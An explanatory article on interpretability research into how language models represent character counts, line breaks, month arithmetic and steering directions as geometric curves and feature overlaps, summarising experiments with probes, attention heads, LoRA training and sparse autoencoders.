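A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, recovered the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. This doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line, because a helix also has an axis along which the count rises.

If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a line, the first and last would be 149 times as far apart as neighbouring counts. Either the largest counts would need very long vectors, or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Language models also rescale their activations between layers, which removes much of the information in a vector's length.

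At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 143. That is a disadvantage if the count is imprecise, and the researchers' probes for individual counts were typically off by about five characters after layer 1.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Suppose the model represents a count of *i* characters by the sine and cosine of 2*i* degrees, so that 180 characters make a full circle. A second version adds waves with two and three times the frequency, at equal strength, which takes six dimensions. The cosine similarity between two counts then depends only on how far apart they are:

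| Difference between the counts | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle, two dimensions | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| Three waves, six dimensions | 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.15 | −0.42 | 0.00 |

The extra waves make nearby counts easier to tell apart. They also make the similarity fall below zero and then rise again, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The researchers found ringing in the model's activations, in their probes and in the decoder vectors of the ten features. They interpret it as a form of interference caused by representing many counts in few dimensions.

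They reproduced the pattern in a simulation without a language model. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. The lack of space is therefore enough to explain the ripples, and finding them in a model does not show that the model uses them.

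### Turning one curve against another

The model stores the character count at the current token but the line width at the earlier line breaks, where a similar set of features measures the distance from one break to the next. An attention head has to compare the two. To set its weights, a head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix, **W**_Q, and an earlier token's activation by another, **W**_K. The score is the dot product of the results, and a higher score gives the earlier token more weight:

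$$s=(\mathbf{W}_Q\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{current}})\cdot(\mathbf{W}_K\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{line break}})$$

Gurnee and colleagues trained one set of probes for character counts and another for line widths, and compared their vectors. Each count was most similar to the width of the same size, but the cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.25. Multiplying the vectors by the matrices of one particular attention head raised the maximum to close to 1, and each count then best matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern. The researchers describe the first head as twisting the curve of counts until it lines up with the curve of widths at a small offset.

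In the one-circle version above, a width of *k* sits at 2*k* degrees. If the head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, the score is proportional to cos(2(*k* − *i* − 5)°). It peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width, so a single head can work for every document.

Plain numbers would not work in this calculation, because the score would be the count times the width. A line with 45 of its 50 characters filled would score 2,250, and a line with 60 of 120 would score 7,200, although the first is much closer to its end. A curve therefore suits a comparison inside an attention head, but it isn't necessary, since a head could instead copy the width to the current token and leave the subtraction to later layers.

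The model combines several such heads with different offsets, because a single head responds similarly on both sides of its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found one whose output was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. In one group of three, the first head's output changed most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The three outputs add up to a curve along which the counts of remaining characters are evenly spaced, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

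### Five characters left

The model now has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. The researchers took activations from about 90% of the way through the layers and calculated one average for each number of characters remaining and one for each length of the next word. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and their curves were only moderately bent. The researchers represented each combination of the two quantities by adding the matching averages.

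If we treat both curves as straight, we can plot the remaining characters on one axis and the length of the next word, including its space, on the other. With five characters left and a word that needs seven, the activation is at (5, 7). The first coordinate minus the second is −2, so the word doesn't fit and the model should break the line. If the next word needs only three characters, the activation is at (5, 3) and the difference is +2, so the word fits. The diagonal where the coordinates are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't. A single neuron with one positive and one negative weight can detect which side of the diagonal an activation is on.

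The arrangement matters here in that the two directions must not coincide. If they did, the model would store only the sum, and a three-character word with five characters left would look the same as a five-character word with three left. But a right angle isn't required. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of *c*, the best linear reading of the difference multiplies random noise in the activation by

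$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c}}$$

This is 1.41 for perpendicular directions, 2 for a cosine of 0.5, and 4.5 for a cosine of 0.9. Opposite directions would give the lowest value, 1, because the activation would then contain the difference itself, but the model could no longer read either quantity separately. A right angle is a good arrangement, and one we would expect by default in a high-dimensional space, but the model could still make the decision with a fair amount of overlap.

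When the researchers applied the boundary from the averaged activations to real text, it had an AUC of 0.91. This means that if you pick one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

The same step appears in individual features. In the "aluminum" example, the feature with the most influence on the prediction is active only when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for "aluminum" as the next word and a feature for being near the end of the line. Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

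The model does not appear to check every possible next word in this way. If it did, it would give the line break the probability of every word too long to fit and leave the other words' relative probabilities unchanged. But its predictions at the end of a line differed considerably from those for the same text without line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model handles words of several tokens, or several plausible next words of different lengths.

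### What the researchers changed and what they only described

The researchers intervened on the count in two ways. First, they removed, at a single early layer, the subspace that contains the curve. The model's loss rose sharply when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect.

Second, they changed the count without changing the text. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count *c*:

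$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{42}+\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the count at the previous word to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed whether the model broke the line. Both kinds of intervention also worked on the two-dimensional subspace for the characters remaining.

These results are strong evidence that the features affect the output. But like the interventions on the weekday circle, they don't test whether the order along the curve matters, because the same substitutions could work if the counts were scattered at random.

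The evidence for twisting comes from the model's weights. It is better than an ordinary correlation because a head's score is by definition a dot product between the two transformed activations, so the scores change if the curves line up differently. However, the researchers measured the alignment with probe vectors, which are estimates, and they report no test in which they changed it. To test whether changing the arrangement changes behaviour, one could alter a group of these heads so that they turn the curve by a further five characters, and then check whether the model breaks its lines five characters early.

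The evidence for perpendicular placement is even weaker. The researchers observed the right angle in averaged activations and showed that a flat boundary would work. They did not change the angle, and the calculation above suggests that a small change would have little effect.

Even so, this is the most detailed account of a language model using the relative position of features as part of a calculation. The researchers identified the heads that compare two curves and the range over which each head is sensitive. The task suits this kind of analysis unusually well, though, because character counts are exact, researchers can label them automatically, and the model had seen a lot of wrapped text in training. Gurnee and colleagues note that the method is straightforward for known numerical quantities but hard to apply to concepts without an obvious scale. They relied on individual features for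 the parts of the calculation that involve meaning.

### Character pairs that disturb the count

Knowing which heads do the counting let the researchers look for inputs that would mislead those heads. Some of the heads normally attend from each line break to the previous one. In code diffs, they also attend to the marker "@@", which is sensible because a new line of code can begin after the marker and its length should be measured from there.

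The marker has no meaning in ordinary prose. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the line lengths the same, the heads split their attention weight between the line break and the marker, and the model no longer predicted the next line break properly. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter. The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked directly which of two lines was shorter.

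They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Before any insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few lowered it a lot, and most of those were associated with code or with separating items. Pairs that received more weight from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability more.

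This supports the account of which heads matter, because the researchers predicted the effect of "@@" from how the heads behave on other text. But the correlation could also arise if code symbols make the model less confident that it is reading wrapped prose, since it would then predict fewer line breaks even with a correct count.

### The count in other models

Only Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so independent checks have to use other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on text with 150-character lines. GPT-2 models predicted the line break correctly in 12% to 20% of cases, while Gemma 2 models reached 71% to 78%. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since a Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 64%, well above the largest GPT-2.

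The stronger models represented the character count along an ordered, helix-like curve. It was usually clearest in layers 3 to 6, whereas in Haiku it was clearest in the very first layers. Todd and colleagues also found such a curve in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that removing it made the line breaks less accurate. In three of T-Tech's models, one turn of the helix took about 155 characters, close to the line width. This may reflect the range of counts more than the model, because the principal components of any smoothly changing sequence tend to be waves that fit its length.

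Being able to read the character count from a model does not guarantee that the model can use it. A linear probe recovered the count slightly better from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model (R² of 0.74) than from the 410-million-parameter one (0.72), but the smaller model predicted only 36% of the line breaks.

### Counting down in other tasks

Comparing two curves may be a general way to track how much of something is left. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model than most in this kind of research. They asked it, for example, to write a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope".

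They patched activations between prompts with different target lengths. Patching the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, worked from about layer 4 to layer 18. After that it had little effect, so the target length must have reached later tokens by layer 18. Only three attention heads in layer 18 moved a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to the words of the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, and their combined output peaked right before the target length.

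The model can also infer a target length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and let it continue a third. They took activations from the closing marks of strings 10 to 24 characters long and patched them into the closing marks of strings 30, 40 or 50 characters long. The model then ended the third string at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings.

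At the three heads, the target lengths and the current positions lay on two curves. For two of the heads, a position was most similar to the target length of the same size, and for the third the match was shifted. The similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku. The patching shows where the model keeps the target length, but this part of the study is descriptive because the researchers did not move the curves relative to each other or remove the heads.

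To find other uses of these heads, the researchers searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations for places where the layer's attention output resembled its output near the end of a sentence. They found the last words of tweets quoted in news articles, the ends of DNA sequences and cryptographic hashes, and the cells of text tables. They picked these examples by hand from a longer list, so the examples show the variety of uses but not how often the heads matter.

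### Do other ordered quantities look the same?

The pattern only partly extends to other quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket nesting depth, code indentation, table position and number size in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one component captured more than 90% of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three components, and number size needed four or five. The averages for number size were in no clear order, although a probe could partly recover the size.

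One dominant component can be misleading. In Gemma 2 2B, bracket depth zero had its own direction, but the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical. This is closer to a yes-or-no feature for being inside brackets than to a counting curve.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between the averages. A score of zero means no rearrangement, and the highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen3 4B and between 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. The score measures the distortion of one curve, whereas the heads in Haiku line up two curves, so a high score is not evidence of the same mechanism. Bassi and Tomar's interventions tested probes rather than behaviour. Swapping three directions between tokens with different indentation lowered a probe's accuracy in Gemma 2 2B from 93% to 43%, which shows where the information is but not whether the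 model uses it.

They suggest that a more general theory predicts the perpendicular placement in Haiku. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) consider text produced by several hidden processes at once. For five processes with three states each, tracking the probability of every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. Shai and colleagues prove that using a separate, perpendicular subspace for each process loses no information as long as the processes remain independent once the tokens are known.

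Small transformers trained on synthetic data of this kind ended up using about ten dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes were slightly dependent, the networks still began with separate subspaces, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later in training.

The remaining space on a line and the length of the next word are a plausible example, since a writer normally chooses words without regard to where the lines will end. But they aren't fully independent given the text. If a line breaks with eight characters to spare, the next word must need more than eight. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that track this unused space. The theory explains why a model would keep the two quantities separate, but it does not show that the decision to break the line depends on the right angle between them.

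## Training a model towards a chosen geometry

The months, weekdays and character counts described above lie on curves that models formed during ordinary training. Researchers moved activations along those curves or erased them, but did not change the curves themselves. Todd and colleagues did change the curves in Llama 3.1 8B, for month arithmetic and for line breaks. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights, to the frozen model and trained it only to move average activations towards an ideal circle or helix. The training objective did not depend on the model's answers.

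### Moving averages onto a circle

For questions about months, the targets were the number circles that the model uses for ordinary addition. A question such as "What month is four months after June?" contains two numbers, 6 for June and 4 for the distance. Todd and colleagues used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 for each number, eight in total. They found the circles with linear probes trained on addition problems, and read each question's position on the circles from the last token at layer 18.

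The ideal angle for a value *v* on a circle with period *T* is 360 × *v*/*T* degrees. A distance of eleven months therefore belongs at 36 degrees on the circle with period 10 and at 198 degrees on the one with period 20. The researchers rotated each ideal circle to fit the model's existing averages as closely as possible, and made its radius 1.45 times that of the averages.

The loss has two terms:

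$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\frac{\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}_v-\boldsymbol{\mu}_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2}}_{\text{mean}}+\lambda\underbrace{\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

In the mean term, **μ̂**_v is the average position of all questions with value *v*, **μ**_v is the target for that value, *V* is the number of values, and *r*₀ is the typical distance of the original averages from their centre. This term is zero when every average equals its target. In the spread term, σ is the typical distance of a single question from the average for its value, and σ₀ is the same distance before training. The researchers chose the ratio τ and the weight λ. When the values were months, they set τ to 1.25, so single questions could scatter 25% more widely than before around a circle that was 45% larger.

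They also tried a loss that pulls every question onto its target, rather than only the averages. Without the spread term, the training questions collapsed almost to single points on the circle. Accuracy reached only 45.0%, compared with 71.2% when the loss moved only the averages, so a tidier circle doesn't always improve accuracy.

### Months

The test set has 1,074 questions, in which the starting month and the distance add up to at most 96. The LoRA has about 55,000 weights, all in layer 4, and was trained on the 210 questions with sums up to 24.

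| Model | All questions | Sums 2–24 | Sums 25–48 | Sums 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| LoRA trained on geometry | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| LoRA trained on answers | 71.9% | 100% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| All weights trained on answers | 63.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 42.2% |

Training on geometry did slightly worse on sums inside the training range and better on the largest ones. But the two LoRA results are the best of many configurations. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8% overall. Training on geometry did better in 61 of 85 comparisons that matched the LoRA's layer and size.

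The result is striking because the method never checks the answer. However, the researchers have to label each question with the month and distance it contains in order to place its target. Part of the gain could come from these labels, whatever shape the targets form.

### Line breaks

For line breaks, Todd and colleagues first checked that Llama keeps a character count like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At layer 5, three principal components captured 96.8% of the variance between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150, and these averages traced a helix that completes one turn in about 155 characters. The researchers then measured how many characters too early the model first predicted a line break, allowing for the length of the next word. Ablating the three components raised this error on 150-character lines from a mean of 7.6 characters to 22.5, while ablating a random three-dimensional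 subspace had no effect.

They then trained a LoRA in layers 0 to 5 to bring the representation of the count closer to an ideal helix. They defined the helix by three probes, two for the angle and one for the count itself. They trained on widths up to 150 characters and tested on widths up to 300.

| Model | Mean error (characters) | Match with an ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
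| LoRA trained on geometry | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| LoRA trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |

Both LoRAs reduced the error, but the model with the better helix made larger errors than the other. If the shape of the count representation were what mainly limited the model's accuracy, the better helix should have come with smaller errors. Ordinary training removed about two thirds of the error while hardly changing the helix.

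One likely reason is that the model has to infer the permitted width from earlier lines as well as count, and the geometric loss did not target that inference. The gap between the two LoRAs was largest when the context contained only one to three earlier lines, and it shrank to about 0.4 characters with five or more.

The R² values also apply only to counts from 20 to 150. For counts from 20 to 300, they fell to 0.18 for the original model, 0.34 for the LoRA trained on geometry and 0.19 for the one trained on line breaks, because the curve does not make a second turn in the three dimensions. The model trained on geometry therefore improved on wide lines without having a good helix there.

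Training on the helix also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary training on line breaks left both scores almost unchanged, as did both kinds of training on months.

### How much of the gain comes from the shape?

To separate the shape from the labels, Todd and colleagues repeated the training with other targets:

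| Training target | Months: accuracy | Line breaks: mean error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| The correct number, read by a linear probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, spread further apart | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Ideal circles or helix in a random subspace | 28.4% | 10.6 |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because its target strengthens the features by enlarging the existing arrangement without changing its shape. For the months of the year, enlargement alone produced 25.6 of the 37 percentage points gained. The remaining 11.4 points are the study's best evidence that the shape itself matters. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because each target had three training runs and the ideal circles had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across runs.

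For line breaks, the shape contributed little. Training a probe to read the correct count reduced the error by 5.6 characters, compared with 6.2 for the helix. A helix in a random subspace reduced it by 2.9, so some of the benefit seems to come from making the model represent the count clearly in any subspace.

The researchers also kept the ideal month circles but assigned the numbers to positions at random. Accuracy fell to 10.2%, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing. This large drop doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement, because later layers had learned which position stands for which number, so shuffling the positions gave them the wrong numbers.

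### Patching the new arrangement into the old model

If the better arrangement causes the better answers, giving the original model that arrangement should improve its answers too. Todd and colleagues tested this by taking the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the trained planes and patching them into the original model. Month accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than after patching a random subspace. The error on line breaks fell from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Results were about the same whether the coordinates came from the model trained on geometry or the one trained on answers.

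The fine-tuning must therefore have changed something else. To find it, the researchers compared the two models' activations at layer 18 and picked the directions in which they differed most. Patching 16 of these directions raised month accuracy to 68.9%, recovering 88% of the gain. Patching only one raised it to 49.2%.

They then tested what information the 16 directions encode by replacing a question's coordinates with an average over other questions. Averages over questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%. Averages over questions with the same distance or the same starting month gave 22.2% and 20.7%, both worse than no patch. The useful change was therefore mostly a clearer representation of the sum, although the loss had targeted only the two numbers being added.

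The change was spread across more directions for line breaks. At layer 5, patching 64 of the 4,096 directions had no effect, and patching 1,024 recovered 68% of the improvement. From layer 14 onwards, patching 64 directions recovered about as much, which suggests that later layers concentrate the benefit in fewer directions.

### What the failed patch might mean

The month patch may have corrected the two numbers too late to change their sum. Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds the numbers in layer 18, and the activations that Todd and colleagues patched already contained the sum, since patching the sum there worked. On this reading, the LoRA improved the numbers in the layers before the addition, where this could affect the sum, and the circles at layer 18 are a trace of that improvement. Patching the same planes just before the addition would be a better test.

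Timing is a weaker explanation for line breaks, because the model uses the count in many later layers. For this task, the researchers may have trained the wrong coordinates. Ablating the three directions of their helix had little effect on lines up to 150 characters, though it increased errors on wider lines. Ablating the top three principal components was much more damaging. Yet training an ideal helix within those components barely helped, reducing the error only to 13.2, while training one in the original three directions helped a lot. If the shape itself is what helps, it is hard to explain why imposing it helped more where the model relies on the count less.

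A probe may also read a number accurately from directions that later layers don't use. In that case, training the model until the probe reads the right value can force the model to compute that value better, but patching those directions has no effect on later layers. This would explain why training worked and patching did not in both tasks.

A more sceptical reading is that the circle has no role, and that any loss requiring the model to keep track of the right numbers would have produced most of the gain. The line-break results fit this reading well, but in the case of months, it doesn't explain why ideal circles worked better than enlarged averages.

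A training target based on Feucht and colleagues' account of the number circles corrected many of the model's errors, which shows that they had identified something real. But the experiments don't show that the circular arrangement caused the correction. To show that, the improvement would have to persist when only the arrangement is transferred from one model to the other.

### Parallel directions and changing rules

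Another experiment trained models towards a geometry that should help them generalise. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes a task given to both people and models. The player sees a nonsense word such as "baf" or "teq", chooses left or right, and receives a reward for a correct choice. Occasionally, all the correct choices reverse without warning. A player who understands that they reverse together can switch the answers for every word after one mistake, while one who has memorised separate answers has to relearn them one at a time.

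If changing the rule shifts the model's activation in the same direction for "baf" as for "teq", weights that reverse the answer for one word will also reverse it for the other. If each word has its own direction for the rule, the model has to learn each reversal separately. Zeng and Wang found that the activations of open Llama and Qwen models were closer to the shared-direction arrangement in sessions where the models generalised from one mistake. When they trained the higher layers towards this kind of geometry, such sessions became 2.7 times as common.

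This gives the third claim a plausible mechanism, which a circle of months lacks. But training the weights can change more than the targeted arrangement, as the month results show, so a higher rate of generalisation does not establish that the parallel directions caused the increase.

### Penalising overlap

Miller and colleagues trained towards a different ideal. They wanted features to overlap as little as possible, so that changing one would leave the others alone. They started from an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned it on maths problems with the loss

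$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}+\lambda\sum_{j<k}(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_k)^2$$

where **d**_j is the decoder vector of feature *j*. The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation, and the second adds up the squared overlaps between all pairs of features. To save computing time, the researchers calculated the second term on 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step.

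The SAE has 65,536 decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other. Their mean squared cosine can be at most 3.5% below that of random directions, by the limit given earlier for evenly spread vectors. The penalty can therefore remove overlap above the chance level, but can push it only slightly below that level.

Miller and colleagues also derive an upper bound on interference. They compare the output probabilities that an ideal, isolated intervention would produce with those the model produces, and take the squared distance between them. If the active features are a random selection with independent strengths, the average distance is at most

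$$\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert^2\,(d-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2+\delta^2)$$

Here *d* is the number of features, μ is the mean squared cosine between them, *K* is the number active at once, σ² is the variance of their strengths, and δ is the size of the push. ‖**A**‖ is the largest factor by which the step from features to output scores can stretch a vector. The bound is proportional to μ.

The bound explains why overlap could spoil an intervention, but it is too loose to be much help in estimating by how much. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2. With 65,536 features, a push of 200 (the strength used in the experiments) and ‖**A**‖ = 1, the bound is above 500,000 even for the best possible arrangement. The derivation also assumes that the model reads each feature with the same vector that writes it, and that no further non-linear layers follow.

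Overlap between features was highest without a penalty and fell steadily as the penalty increased. Miller and colleagues conclude that features do not become more orthogonal on their own. This is consistent with the results from toy networks, where overlap between correlated features was often useful. However, the evidence comes from the decoder vectors of one SAE after fine-tuning, not from directions found independently in Gemma.

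Reducing the overlap did not hurt the model's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, which was about the same at every penalty and trended slightly upward. If the overlaps had carried knowledge that the model needed for these problems, accuracy should have fallen. But the researchers fine-tuned the model after changing the SAE, which gave it a chance to compensate.

### How much more isolated were the interventions?

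With the strongest penalty, substituted names appeared more often, so the intended effect became more reliable. That doesn't show that side effects became smaller. Miller and colleagues measured those in two ways: the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order, and the difference between the mixes of SAE features active in the two answers, which is zero if they match. They also tested animals and places. Each cell gives the result without a penalty, then with the strongest one:

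| Words swapped | New word appears | Original wording kept | Difference in active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 62.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 77.3% | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 90.6% → 93.4% | 76.1% → 81.9% | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Places | 60.0% → 56.4% | 89.8% → 89.4% | 0.236 → 0.182 |

For names, the improvement in isolation was slight, and the weaker penalties made both measures worse. Animals improved on all three measures. For places, the new word appeared less often, though the answers often had no reason to mention the place. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same procedure again made the new name appear more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more completely.

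These swaps were also fairly easy to isolate, since a person's name doesn't affect the arithmetic. Swapping a quantity or an operation would be a harder test, because a correct intervention would have to change some later steps and leave others alone.

### The model's features or the dictionary's?

During the first stage of training, Gemma's weights were frozen, so the penalty could change only the SAE's dictionary. Gemma's activations stayed the same, and the SAE learned to describe them with vectors that overlapped less. As the earlier example of "animal", "mammal" and "bird" showed, two dictionaries can describe the same activations even if the angles between their vectors are very different.

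In the second stage, Miller and colleagues froze the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13, and trained a LoRA in the model around it. Layer 14 now received only sums of at most 20 decoder vectors, so the dictionary became part of the model and later layers had to work with its geometry. The experiment therefore changed an arrangement that the modified model used, but we cannot tell from it whether the original Gemma's features overlap more or less than the first dictionary suggested.

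It is also unclear whether the features still represented the same concepts. Every feature the researchers report had the same dictionary index at all four penalties, which they take as evidence that the penalty changed the angles but not the concepts. However, the model with the strongest penalty used about a third fewer features than the model without a penalty. Either the remaining features must have come to represent some of what the missing ones did, or the model must have stopped representing some distinctions. A cleaner swap might therefore come as much from the smaller number of features as from the angles between them.

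Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give another reason to be careful about reading interference from a dictionary's angles. They define the effective interference between two features as

$$I_{ij}=(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

where π is how often both are active together and *M* is the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose *M* is 4. A pair with a cosine of 0.3 that meets in one token in a thousand scores 0.0012, while a pair with a cosine of only 0.05 that meets in one token in ten scores 0.02, about 17 times as much. The penalty of Miller and colleagues does the reverse. It depends only on the cosine, so it weighs the first pair 36 times as heavily.

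That may still be sensible for interventions. Replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, as Miller and colleagues did in one example, activates features together that rarely meet in ordinary text, so their overlap can matter even if it normally doesn't. (The model turned Mike into Aquaman and still solved the problem.)

Costa and Tolooshams also found that the overlaps depend on how the SAE is built. In SAEs trained on activations from a small Pythia model, using the same unit-length vectors to read and write features, with no bias, reduced the overlap between features that were active together. Adding a bias or separate reading vectors let more of that overlap remain. The language model was the same throughout, so these differences come from the SAEs. To test whether the penalty also changed how Gemma's own layers write features, one could train a new SAE without the penalty on each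 of the four models, using activations from just before the inserted SAE, and compare the angles between features across models.

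## Steering one feature and moving others

Miller and colleagues penalised overlap between feature directions so that steering one feature would affect others less. The interference formula gives the exact effect of overlap at the steered layer. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of 8 units along one changes the reading along the other by 2.4. How much of that change reaches the output has to be measured, because later layers can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else.

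Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a local approximation for these later layers. If someone adds *s* units along direction **v**_i, and *s* is small, a measure of the output *y*_k changes by about

$$\Delta y_k\approx s\;\mathbf{g}_k(\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here *y*_k could be the log-odds of calling a word "kind" rather than "cruel". The gradient **g**_k(**h**) is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises *y*_k fastest. It works like a reading direction for the rest of the model, and it can differ from one text to the next. The cosine similarity between two steering directions **v**_i and **v**_k is therefore a good predictor of how steering along **v**_i changes *y*_k only if **v**_k points roughly the same way as **g**_k and **g**_k stays fairly constant across texts.

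### Directions from human ratings

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as warm–cold and soft–hard. Ratings on dozens of scales depended largely on three qualities: how good, how strong and how active a thing seems.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale, and kept 301 words and 28 scales. To turn a scale into a direction, they took ten pairs of opposites with similar meanings, such as good–bad and great–awful, and averaged the differences between their embeddings:

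$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{\mathbf{a}_j^{+}-\mathbf{a}_j^{-}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_j^{+}-\mathbf{a}_j^{-}\rVert}$$

A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its embedding and **d**. In three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the directions for many pairs of scales had a cosine below 0.05, but many others overlapped more, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions. Scales that people rate similarly tended to have larger cosines, with a correlation of 0.76 between cosine and rated similarity. Whitening the embeddings, as Park and colleagues did to make separable features perpendicular, lowered the match between word positions and human ratings by about 20%. This supports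 the older view that overlap between related features carries knowledge.

To test for side effects, Kozlowski and colleagues asked the models questions such as whether they associate "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They then moved the embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful" by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked again. In this example, the answers also shifted towards "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales in each of the three models. They were largest in the smallest model, where the answers shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs.

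Embeddings are an easy case for this test because they hold little besides the word's own meaning. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the test in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, with 360 words and 32 scales. They steered only the tokens of the word being judged, for example pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" before the model judged whether it was soft or hard. The model answered at a later token, so the change had to pass through attention and all the remaining layers. The side effects still followed the cosine similarity in direction and size. Both the intended effects and the side effects were about ten times smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, so the cosine can rank side effects within a model but does not give their absolute size.

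These results are good evidence that the arrangement of features predicts the side effects of steering, but associations learned from human writing could still be the cause. A better test would compare pairs of scales that people consider equally related but whose directions overlap by different amounts. If the pairs with more overlap still had larger side effects, human associations alone could not explain the pattern.

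### Sixty-seven behaviours

Most people who steer a model want to change how it behaves over a whole answer. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested 67 such behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They derived a direction for each behaviour from contrasting prompts. Depending on the model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change.

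The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the side effect of behaviour A on behaviour B as the slope of B's score against the steering strength of A. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, and the median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

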